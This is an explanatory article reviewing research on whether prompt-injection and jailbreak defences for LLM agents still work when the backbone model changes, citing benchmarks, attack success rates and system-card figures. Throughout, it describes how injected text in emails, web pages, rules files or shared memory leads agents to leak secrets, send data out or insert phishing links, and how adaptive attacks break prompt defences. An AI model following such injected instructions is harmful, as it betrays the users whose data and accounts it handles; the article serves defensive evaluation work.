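# Whether defences for LLM-based systems still work when the underlying model changes

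## What a defence test measures and what is claimed from it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers build products around LLMs, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that book travel or sort mail, and each whole product is an LLM-based system. The backbone is the model within the system that processes the input and determines what the system says or does next. Text from an attacker can make the system leak data, send messages or produce material that its developers wanted it to withhold. A defence is anything developers add to the system or to the backbone to make those attacks fail.

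Researchers can only test a defence in a working system with a particular backbone model, so the result depends on both the defence and the backbone. Providers release new models several times a year, and developers switch backbones to save money or gain ability. Whether the defence still works after a switch is a separate empirical question, which published tests often don't answer.

### An assistant that reads email

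*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare systems. It includes a simulated assistant with access to a user's inbox, calendar and cloud storage. The assistant has 24 tools, which are program functions for jobs such as reading a day's appointments or sending an email. When the user asks how many appointments there are today, the software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the question into a text called the context, and passes it to the backbone (the underlying model). The backbone returns either an answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, program code runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the backbone again. The loop stops when the backbone returns an answer or the software reaches its step limit.

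Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) formalise this loop in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They treat the backbone as a function m from contexts to outputs, and the rest of the agent as four pieces of ordinary code, which turn the request into a first context, process each output into the next context, check whether to stop, and format the final reply. The backbone keeps no memory between calls, so whatever influences its next output has to be in the context. They note in a footnote that, in practice, a call to m also passes through any guardrails the provider has installed. For a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its provider's interface, m therefore means the model plus an unknown set of guardrails.

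A language model's context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and the model has no formal way to separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows it. One of the attacker's goals in *AgentDojo* is to get a security code out of the inbox and sent to an outside address. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

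A defence can act at several points in the loop. The developer can put marks around tool results and tell the backbone, in the prompt, to obey nothing between them. The model's maker can train the backbone to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results. A guard model, a second model that inspects the traffic, can check a proposed action before the code carries it out, and *StepGuard* (2026) tests its guard at that point. Program code can also block email to unknown addresses, and that rule stays the same whichever model proposed the email.

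### Attack success, utility and the defence effect

To score an attack, Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task in an environment with every attacker's goal there. The email and calendar environment has 40 user tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases. Three other environments (a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency) bring the total to 629. The injected text goes where outsiders' text would naturally appear, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that it sits inside realistic content, not just at the end of a tool's reply. After each run, code checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred such checks to a language model judge because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

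The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The baseline ASR is the ASR on the same backbone without the defence. Utility is how well the system still does its legitimate work, which Debenedetti and colleagues measure both with and without an attack.

Evaluations should report utility alongside ASR, because a system that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises most published evaluations for reporting the share of attacks stopped but not the share of legitimate actions stopped by mistake. It gives the hypothetical example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but is unusable because it wrongly flags 40% of ordinary behaviour.

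The attacks are either static or adaptive. A static attack set is a fixed list written before the defence existed. The tester designs or tunes an adaptive attack against the particular defence, as a real attacker with enough time would do.

Three things, then, determine a measured ASR, and a short notation keeps them apart. Let R(d, m, a) be the ASR of attack set a on backbone m under defence d, and let "none" stand for no defence. The effect of the defence on backbone m is

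R(none, m, a) − R(d, m, a).

*AgentDojo* gives an example in which the backbone m is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a is the strongest of the paper's fixed injection messages. With no defence, R is 57.7%. Repeating the user's request after every tool result lowers R to 27.8%, an effect of 29.9 percentage points. A tool filter, in which the backbone picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside text, lowers R to 7.5%, an effect of 50.2 points. In both cases, the baseline must come from the same set of runs as the defended result. In the paper's separate comparison of ten undefended backbones, R for GPT-4o is 47.7% under the same kind of message. Using that baseline, repeating the request would seem to lower R by only 19.9 points.

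Since R cannot fall below zero, the effect cannot exceed the baseline. A defence that removes 50 points on one backbone cannot do so on another where the attack rarely works. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports such a case with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which it describes as a frontier model. Without a defence, the static attack succeeds in fewer than 10% of cases. PIGuard, a detector of injected text, reduces that to 0.0%, but utility without any attack falls from 89.5% to 54.4%. The defence therefore lowers attack success by less than ten points and utility by 35.1 points, so the 0.0% reported alone would overstate its benefit.

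The same experiment shows how much the result depends on a. Attacks generated by the benchmark got through PIGuard in 8.2% of cases overall and in 13.2% in the banking environment, which is higher than the static attack's success rate against the undefended model. This comparison mixes two attack sets, so it does not show that PIGuard makes the model more vulnerable. Measuring the defence's effect under the generated attacks also requires their ASR on the undefended model.

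ASR also depends on who or what judged success, how many tries the attacker had, and the software around the backbone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that reported ASR reductions are not directly comparable across attacks, models, judges and budgets, and that the evidence supports no universal ranking of defences. Subtracting one ASR from another is useful only when these conditions are the same for both.

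### Claims about one system, one family and all systems

For any defence one could in principle fill in R(d, m, a) for every backbone in existence. Authors fill in a few values. Debenedetti and colleagues ran their undefended attack on ten backbones and their defences on GPT-4o alone, which had the highest utility of the models they could test in depth at the time. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) measures a training method called InstruCoT on four backbones: two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all open-weight (anyone can download, run and alter their parameters) and all with seven or eight billion parameters. Its subtitle speaks of "Securing LLMs". From measurements like these an author can make claims of three different sizes:

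- A system claim: the defence lowered ASR by a stated amount on the backbones tested, inside the software tested, against the attacks tested.
- A family claim: it does so for a line of related models, such as the Llama models, including sizes and versions that nobody tested.
- A general claim: it does so for LLM-based systems, whatever the backbone.

A defence test directly supports a claim about the system tested. Extending that claim to the model's family requires assuming that related models behave alike under attack. A general claim also covers models from other makers and models that do not exist yet, so no number of tested models can prove it, though a wide sample and a good explanation of why the defence works can make it more plausible. If the defence has no effect on even one model, the claim that it works on every model is false, but the claim about the original system still stands.

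*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on coding agents, limits its claim to the system it tested. Marking off untrusted text with delimiters lowered attack success on all five models tested with this defence, but the paper restricts its absolute attack success rates to Mini-SWE-Agent, the agent software (or harness) in which it measured them. Its replay tests support this restriction, since only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent succeeded again when replayed against two other harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The models that were most vulnerable in the original harness were also not reliably the most vulnerable in the new ones.

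*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) goes much further. It tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive LLM-powered agent and concludes that "every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke." To show that the weakness was not limited to one model, it also tested attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three leaked every secret planted in them. But those three ran with their default safety settings, so the comparison measures how well the models resist attacks without an added defence, R(none, m, a). It provides little evidence of how much protection each of the nine configurations would add to each model.

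All current backbones take instructions and data in the same stream, so an attack that exploits this on three models from three companies will probably have some success on a fourth. The inference from tested models to untested ones is weaker for a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noted in an older setting that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. To claim that a defence works in general, one has to show this for every backbone.

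Defences can be tested on a wider range of models. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating injection defences, lists ten backbone models, four open-weight and six closed, though its default is the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

### The precedent of image classifiers

The habit of proposing a defence, testing it on a convenient set-up and reporting a low ASR predates LLM-based systems. It comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a classifier name the wrong object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten methods they examined for detecting such images. In an early case of a result that did not carry over, the detector that worked best on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was completely ineffective on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs.

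A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The standard attack follows the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. Seven of the nine defences seemed strong because the gradient was missing, random or unusable. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but this attack could not find them. The researchers used attacks that worked around the gradient problem and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one in part.

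Authors then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences whose authors had tried to attack them adaptively. Defences have improved only a little since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, as still robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and does not transfer to other kinds of attack. The paper finds no defence that combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

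Nasr and colleagues, several of whom took part in that earlier work, think that testing has since got worse. Evaluations of LLM defences commonly reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a generic attack algorithm on a small budget. To show the problem, the group broke twelve published defences. In the notation above, their complaint is that the attacks chosen for a were too weak. A narrow choice of m can also make a defence look better than it is.

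### How common the over-general claim is

*Chasing Shadows*, a review by Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), has the best count of how often LLM security researchers apply findings from the models they tested to models they have not tested. They call this the surrogate fallacy. It is one of nine pitfalls they looked for, and they support it with their own experiments on different versions of the same models.

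They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from January 2023 to December 2024 at eight leading conferences, four in computer security and four in software engineering, and found over 1,000 candidates. They kept the 72 peer-reviewed papers that either evaluate the security or safety of LLMs or apply LLMs to a security task, provided the model was essential to the method. Fifteen researchers labelled the papers. Each paper had two readers, who labelled it independently and then met to resolve their differences. A larger group took the cases the two could not agree on.

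Under the guidelines, reviewers checking for the surrogate fallacy were to look for explicit claims. The fallacy counted as "present" when a paper tested a small Llama model and stated a conclusion about much larger or proprietary models. It counted as "partly present" when a paper made a very vague statement about what "LLMs" can or cannot do. Reviewers also used "partly present" when a pitfall affected only some of a paper's results. Extending a result to an untested access method, for example from a programming interface to the public website, also counted as the fallacy.

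| Label for the surrogate fallacy | Papers (of 72) | Of these, papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 14 | 3 |
| Partly present | 19 | 2 |
| Likely present | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 (47.2%) | 5 |

Nearly half the papers (34) generalised too far on the broad count, and 19.4% did on the strict one. Five of the 34 (14.7%) discussed the issue, close to the 15.7% average for all nine pitfalls.

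These labels involve a good deal of judgement, because the reviewers had to decide how much an author meant by a loose plural. They agreed less on the surrogate fallacy than on any of the other eight pitfalls, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 compared with a mean of 0.55 over all nine (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). The 47.2% is therefore a rough figure.

The figure also covers LLM security research as a whole. About half of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves, including attacks, and the rest use language models for jobs such as finding bugs in code. Evertz and colleagues deliberately report pitfalls in aggregate, not by paper, and give no separate rate for papers that propose defences.

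The sample ends in 2024, and no later review has repeated the count in the same way. *SoK* (2026), which compares itself with 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks, still finds that many benchmarks use few target models and that some never test defences on more than one model family or version.

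## How much attack success varies with the backbone before any defence is added

Tests show that undefended models differ greatly in how easy they are to attack, which makes it risky to apply a result from one model to another. Identical attacks succeed many times as often on some models as on others, and the attack success rate (ASR) for a single model can range from 0% to 100% depending on which point in the system is attacked. These differences also affect defence tests, because the baseline ASR determines how many test cases a researcher needs to see any effect.

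### The b3 benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues built b3, the "backbone breaker benchmark", to compare backbones separately from the software around them. Since a backbone keeps no memory between calls, they could take a single call out of an agent's run and test it alone. Each of these tests, called a threat snapshot, consists of the full context the backbone would receive at that moment, the place where the attacker's text goes, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how far the attack succeeded. Every backbone can be tested with the same context and attack. The rest of the agent never runs, so a permission check that would have stopped an email in practice cannot affect the score.

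The benchmark has ten invented applications. In a cycling coach, the attacker tries to extract the confidential system prompt. In a travel planner, a malicious web page tries to get a phishing link into the itinerary. A code reviewer reads a poisoned rules file that asks for malicious code, and a legal assistant retrieves a court filing that asks it to email out protected witness details. Each application comes at three protection levels:

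- Level 1 has a system prompt with minimal security instructions.
- Level 2 has a more detailed system prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text in the context.
- Level 3 is level 1 with an added judge, and the judge is the same backbone.

The attacks came from 947 people who played a trial of an online game, Gandalf Agent Breaker. They attacked the ten applications, and the game assigned each player one of seven backbones at random. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above the game's pass mark of 75 out of 100. Bazinska and colleagues sent each successful attack to all seven backbones, averaged its scores, and kept the seven attacks with the highest averages for each application and level. With ten applications and three levels, that left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total.

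A model under test faces all 21 attacks for an application at each of its three levels. The testers repeat every attempt five times, because a language model can answer the same input differently. With 30 snapshots this makes 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 scored outputs, and the vulnerability score is their plain average:

V(m) = (sum of the 3,150 scores of model m) / 3,150

A lower score is safer. V runs from 0 to 1, like an ASR, but an output can earn partial credit. In a corporate email application, for example, the score averages three fields of the attacker's intended message, so an email with the right sender and recipient but none of the intended text scores two-thirds. V is also a poor measure of how often ordinary attackers succeed. The 210 selected attacks had a mean score of 0.56, while the weaker attacks that the team released to the public had a mean of 0.18.

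### Results on 34 models

Bazinska and colleagues report testing 34 models, though their list has 35 entries. The newest is from November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Other models' scores varied widely on the same attacks, with xAI's Grok 4 at 0.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at 0.59.

Some models offer a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Turning it on lowered the vulnerability score of most models that have it. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which did worse. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only above a certain model size, and note that Zou and colleagues (2025), who studied a public attack competition, reached a different conclusion.

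Model size had no meaningful effect when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better, mainly at the small end of the size range. GPT-5 nano scored 0.38, GPT-5 mini 0.31 and GPT-5 0.28, where lower is better. The pattern was irregular, however. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models with 120 and 20 billion parameters scored almost the same (0.44 and 0.45), and Claude Opus 4 (0.31) did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (0.25). A researcher who tests a defence on a small model to save money therefore can't assume that the large model in the same family starts from a lower baseline.

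Models that scored higher on a public index of agentic ability tended to be less vulnerable to attack. Bazinska and colleagues think this is because better models are less likely to confuse the system's instructions with an outsider's. But the two most capable models on that index, GPT-5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Newer models also tended to be slightly more secure than older ones, though their release dates covered a short period.

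Closed models ranked highest, but the paper acknowledges that they were tested with their providers' guardrails, while the open-weight models had none. The result therefore does not show that the closed models themselves are more robust. The gap was also not large, as Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model, scored 0.34, better than GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

The ranking changed with the type of task. A model that was good at refusing a user's direct request for its hidden instructions was not always as good at ignoring instructions in a document to call a tool. Bazinska and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a backbone based on its intended use. They did not measure whether safer models were also less useful.

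The protection level hardly affected the ranking of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first at all three levels, and the paper concludes that the type of defence should not influence the choice of backbone. That is reasonable advice for choosing a model, but it does not mean that a defence has the same effect on every model. If a stronger prompt lowered one model's score from 0.20 to 0.19 and another's from 0.50 to 0.25, the ranking would stay the same, even though the prompt had barely helped the safer model and had halved the other's score.

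The ranking also depends on the quality of the attacks. The team had a language model rewrite the attacks for ten new applications and then rewrite them again for the original applications. The ranking under these weaker attacks had a correlation of 0.57 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order did not change when the team removed each model's results on attacks that players had developed against it.

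### One model at 0% and at 100%

A single score per model can hide large differences between attack surfaces, the channels through which an attacker's text enters a system. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked injected text through a small pipeline of agents to see where each model stopped it. The agents had to summarise a document and email the summary to a supervisor. The injection asked for a further email to an outside address and contained a random token, which a logging program looked for in every tool call. The program recorded how far the token got:

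- Exposed: the token appears in a tool result that the agent reads.
- Persisted: the agent writes it into shared memory.
- Relayed: a second agent reads it from that memory.
- Executed: the token appears in an outgoing message.

Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attacked runs that reach the last stage. Without a defence, ASR was 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% in 164 runs for the two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek Chat v3 had an ASR of 25% (17 of 68 runs), but its results varied widely by scenario, so a different number of runs per scenario would have produced a different average. The injection failed in all 24 runs where it was already in the agent's stored memory. It succeeded in all 8 runs where it arrived in a web page or database result, and in all 8 where one agent passed a summary of a poisoned web page to another. In the remaining scenario, which first asked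 the agent to raise its own permissions, it succeeded in 1 of 28 runs.

The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. With Wang and Zhang's type of 95% confidence interval, 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and 8 out of 8 with a rate of at least 68%. They suspect that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored records, though they could not confirm this from its outputs alone. All the scenarios use one kind of task and plainly worded injections, so the figures may not hold for other tasks or better attacks.

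Tracking the stages also showed that the Claude models stopped the attack when they wrote summaries. In all 40 runs of the two-agent scenario, they read the poisoned page but left the token out of the summary, so the next agent never saw it. In a small follow-up with PDF files, another model wrote the poisoned memory and Claude Haiku 4.5 only had to read it. The attack succeeded in two of three runs. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a backbone's 0% attack success rate may depend on its position in the pipeline.

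Wang and Zhang also tried four defences: a keyword filter on memory writes, a second model that checked outgoing tool requests, delimiters around documents, and all three together. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, ASR stayed at 100% under every defence, both when the injection arrived in a tool result and in the two-agent scenario. Wang and Zhang attribute this mostly to defences that monitored a different channel from the one the attack used. The memory filter did stop every attack in the PDF follow-up, but that test also had only a few runs.

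Anthropic's tests show a similar difference between coding environments and graphical interfaces. According to VentureBeat, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

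### What developers report for current models

Most of the models in these two studies now have successors. Many of the available figures for current models come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Developers report these figures themselves, even when an outside firm supplied the attacks.

The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that also runs public attack competitions such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these rates for an attacker who has 15 attempts:

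| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, so the number of attempts changes the baseline by a factor of roughly ten. The rate within k attempts can't be reliably calculated from the single-attempt rate p as 1 − (1 − p)^k, because that formula assumes every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The formula predicts a 99% success rate within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%, probably because some scenarios are broken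 within a few attempts while others resist almost every attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses Gray Swan's attacks, and reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had reported 20.0% for Sol, also within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figures come from a set of 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in early 2026, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, which comes from a different attack set. Players wrote OpenAI's set months before Astra's release in September, and probably did not tune the attacks against it. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so 8.5% is not strictly the rate for an undefended model.

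In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, ASR fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The attacks come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and the company also trained Astra against this kind of attacker, so the result may overstate its robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives ASRs from the same kind of test for Sol's sister models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol did worst of these three, but it is the most robust GPT-5.6 model on Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's card, so the order within one model family changed with the attack set.

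Not every developer publishes comparable figures. A spring 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results on four surfaces and at several attempt counts, OpenAI reported a single score on one surface, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published more.

Gray Swan now also runs a public tracker, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Open-weight models generally did worse in the tracker, but as in b3, providers' filters may account for part of the closed models' lead.

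### The effect of a very low baseline

Depending on the backbone, the baseline attack success rate (ASR) in a defence test may be near 90% or near zero. If a defence halves the ASR on the 629 cases of *AgentDojo*, successful attacks fall from about 315 to 157 on a backbone with a 50% baseline, but only from about 6 to 3 on one with a 1% baseline.

Chance could easily produce the drop from 6 successes to 3. If the defence did nothing, each of the nine successes would be equally likely to occur in the run with the defence or the run without it, and a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur 51% of the time. A drop from 315 to 157 would practically never happen by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5% significance level requires about 55 cases in each run when the baseline success rate is 50%, and about 4,700 when it is 1%. These figures assume that the cases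 are independent, but benchmark cases that share tasks are not fully independent.

If no attack succeeds against a model without a defence, repeating the same test with the defence added can't show whether it helps. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The model may still be vulnerable, because even if 129 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

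Developers have begun to retire tests whose attacks rarely succeed against new models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness evaluations as saturated by the company's latest models, and the Astra system card drops two older injection tests for the same reason. A defence evaluated with such attacks may show a large effect on an older backbone and none on a current one, because the current model already resists them.

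Researchers can report a defence's effect in percentage points or as a share of the baseline. When the baseline is low, the first measure makes the effect look too small, and the second makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the example above, the defence removes 25 points on the less robust backbone and half a point on the more robust one. The half-point reduction looks almost worthless, even though the defence halved the number of successful attacks on both. Reporting a 50% reduction for each, however, makes three fewer successes look as well established as nearly 160 fewer. A large reduction in points can also distract from the attacks that still succeed. With the defence, the less robust backbone still has an ASR of 25%, which is 25 times the more robust backbone's rate without it.

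Anthropic published tests of two generations of safeguards for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, on four backbones. The tests used an internal attacker that tries and combines many known injection techniques.

| Backbone | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Reduction with improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 11.8 points (86%) |
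| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 11.9 points (86%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 9.6 points (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6.6 points (83%) |

The improved safeguards have almost the same effect on all four models when measured as a share of the baseline, although in percentage points they seem nearly twice as effective on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.5. The relative figure is more informative here because each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

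The old safeguards worked less consistently, even across models from one company. They clearly lowered ASR on the two Sonnet models, by about 3 points, or 22% of the baseline, but the drop was 0.9 points on Haiku 4.5 and 0.4 points on Opus 4.5. If the attempts are independent, chance alone could produce either of those smaller drops in samples of this size.

Whether a drop in attack success rate is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting rate can also change which test shows the larger improvement. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the rate fell by 3.6 percentage points in OpenAI's internal test and by 18.5 on Gray Swan's attacks. As a share of Sol's rate, the drop was larger in the internal test, at 94% compared with 69% on Gray Swan's attacks.

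## Defences written into the prompt

A prompt defence changes only the text that the model receives, not its parameters. Developers can therefore add one to any model, open-weight or closed, and copy it word for word when they switch to another. The new model may respond differently to the same words because its developers trained it on different examples of whose instructions to follow and what to refuse.

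### How the common types work

A mail program might ask a backbone whether each incoming email is spam, and an attacker can write an email that contains an instruction to label it harmless. A prompt defence against this needs little text. In the templates for this task in *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), the developer marks the untrusted text with delimiters by putting a row of dashes before and after the email and telling the backbone that the email is between them. Spotlighting, a group of such techniques from 2024, also includes inserting a marker throughout the untrusted text or encoding it, which helps only if the backbone can still read the result. According to *PARSE* (2026), delimiters add no overhead and work against injections with an obvious form, but give no signal when the malicious text resembles the rest of the document.

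Developers can also repeat the task after the email, a defence called sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues say it is meant to keep the model from "forgetting" the request. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both sandwiching and spotlighting. Because sandwiching relies on order, its effect depends on how strongly the most recent text influences the underlying model.

A reminder is a warning in the prompt. A reminder against injections instructs the model not to carry out commands that appear in the email, and one against jailbreaks instructs it to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. A reminder doesn't teach the model what is harmful, so it can only draw on the underlying model's existing refusal training.

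A paraphrasing defence has a model rewrite the input, and the backbone then answers the rewritten version. The rewriting is meant to remove odd phrasing or encoding that an attack needs, but *PARSE* points out that it also alters legitimate wording. If the backbone does its own paraphrasing, changing the backbone changes both steps.

Developers usually write these texts by hand, but a program can also search for one. It proposes many candidates, tries each against a set of attacks and keeps the best. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, define the result in a way that shows where the backbone comes in. In terms of the ASR R(d, m, a), the search returns

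d\*(m) = the candidate d with the lowest R(d, m, a).

The chosen text is the best candidate for m. On another backbone, a different candidate may have the lowest ASR.

Comparisons between types of prompt defence have the same limit. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that an automated attacker needed 49 rounds to get past security rules in the system prompt, 84 to get past delimiters, 247 to get past a stated order of priority between instructions, and 277 to get past rules placed at both ends of the prompt. The paper tested these defences only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results give no reason to expect the same order on another underlying model.

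### How models tell roles apart

Chat software divides the context with role tags, which mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Model makers train their models to give system text the most authority and to treat tool results only as information. A developer's delimiters and reminders are ordinary text inside one of these roles, and so is the attacker's message.

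Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags influence a model's internal state. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn, and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were otherwise identical, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran the probes on 200 real conversations in each of four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the wording affected the probes' results more than the tags did. The probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

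Other cues had a similar effect. The later text appeared in the context, the less it registered as system text, even when system tags were inserted. Plain statements about a text's source also worked. The researchers placed one fixed command inside 212 templates. About a quarter of the templates claimed that the command came from the user, and these produced all of the top 5% of "user" readings. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, 2% succeeded in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

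These experiments show that wording, position and plain claims can override role tags in the models tested, and that the probe's reading predicts whether an attack will work. They do not show that prompt defences work by changing those readings, since Ye and colleagues leave open the use of probes to evaluate defences. That is still a reasonable conjecture, because a delimiter instruction is itself a plain claim about where some text came from, and an attacker can make a competing claim. But all four models showed much the same pattern, so the probes do more to explain why prompt defences are weak than why their strength differs between models.

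### The seven-model jailbreak study

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) put 250 harmful prompts to each of seven small open-weight models from five developers. The prompts fell into five groups of 50: plain requests, role-play, hypothetical scenarios, attempts to override the model's rules, and requests disguised by ciphers or unusual spelling. Without a defence, ASR ranged from 17.2% on Llama-3-8B to 62.0% on Mistral-7B.

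Niloy and Rahaman tried a reminder, paraphrasing, and two filters that block suspicious inputs before they reach the underlying model. They tested these defences on only two of the seven models, using 20 prompts per defence on each model (ten disguised requests and ten role-plays).

| Defence | ASR on Mistral-7B | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Reminder to refuse | 10% | 5% |
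| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Filter for unusual characters and encodings | 50% | 45% |

The reminder cut the attack success rate by 40 percentage points on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Paraphrasing did equally well on Llama-3.1-8B but failed on Mistral-7B, where successful attacks rose from 10 to 12. Niloy and Rahaman consider these counts too small to support a strong claim.

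They suggest that paraphrasing may remove wording that a model's refusals depend on, but they did not test this. Paraphrasing may instead turn disguised requests into plain ones, which would help only if the model refuses plain requests. This would fit their results without a defence, where Mistral-7B gave at least partly harmful answers to 46% of the plain requests and Llama-3.1-8B to none. Because each model paraphrased its own inputs, the results don't show whether Mistral wrote worse paraphrases or was readier to answer them. Giving both models the same paraphrases would separate these possibilities.

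The scoring is a more serious weakness. Niloy and Rahaman first used a simple rule that counted a response as a successful attack unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals or was shorter than 50 characters. The list had only straight apostrophes, so the rule missed refusals such as "I can't" when they contained a curly one. At least 80 of the 472 successes it counted were refusals, including 49 of the 102 counted for Llama-3.1-8B. The rule also counted many responses as successes when the model had tried and failed to decode a disguised request.

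This fault created an apparent gap between two versions of Llama. Under the rule, the attack success rate was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the update had weakened the model's safety training. When another model, Phi-4-14B, judged the content of the responses instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

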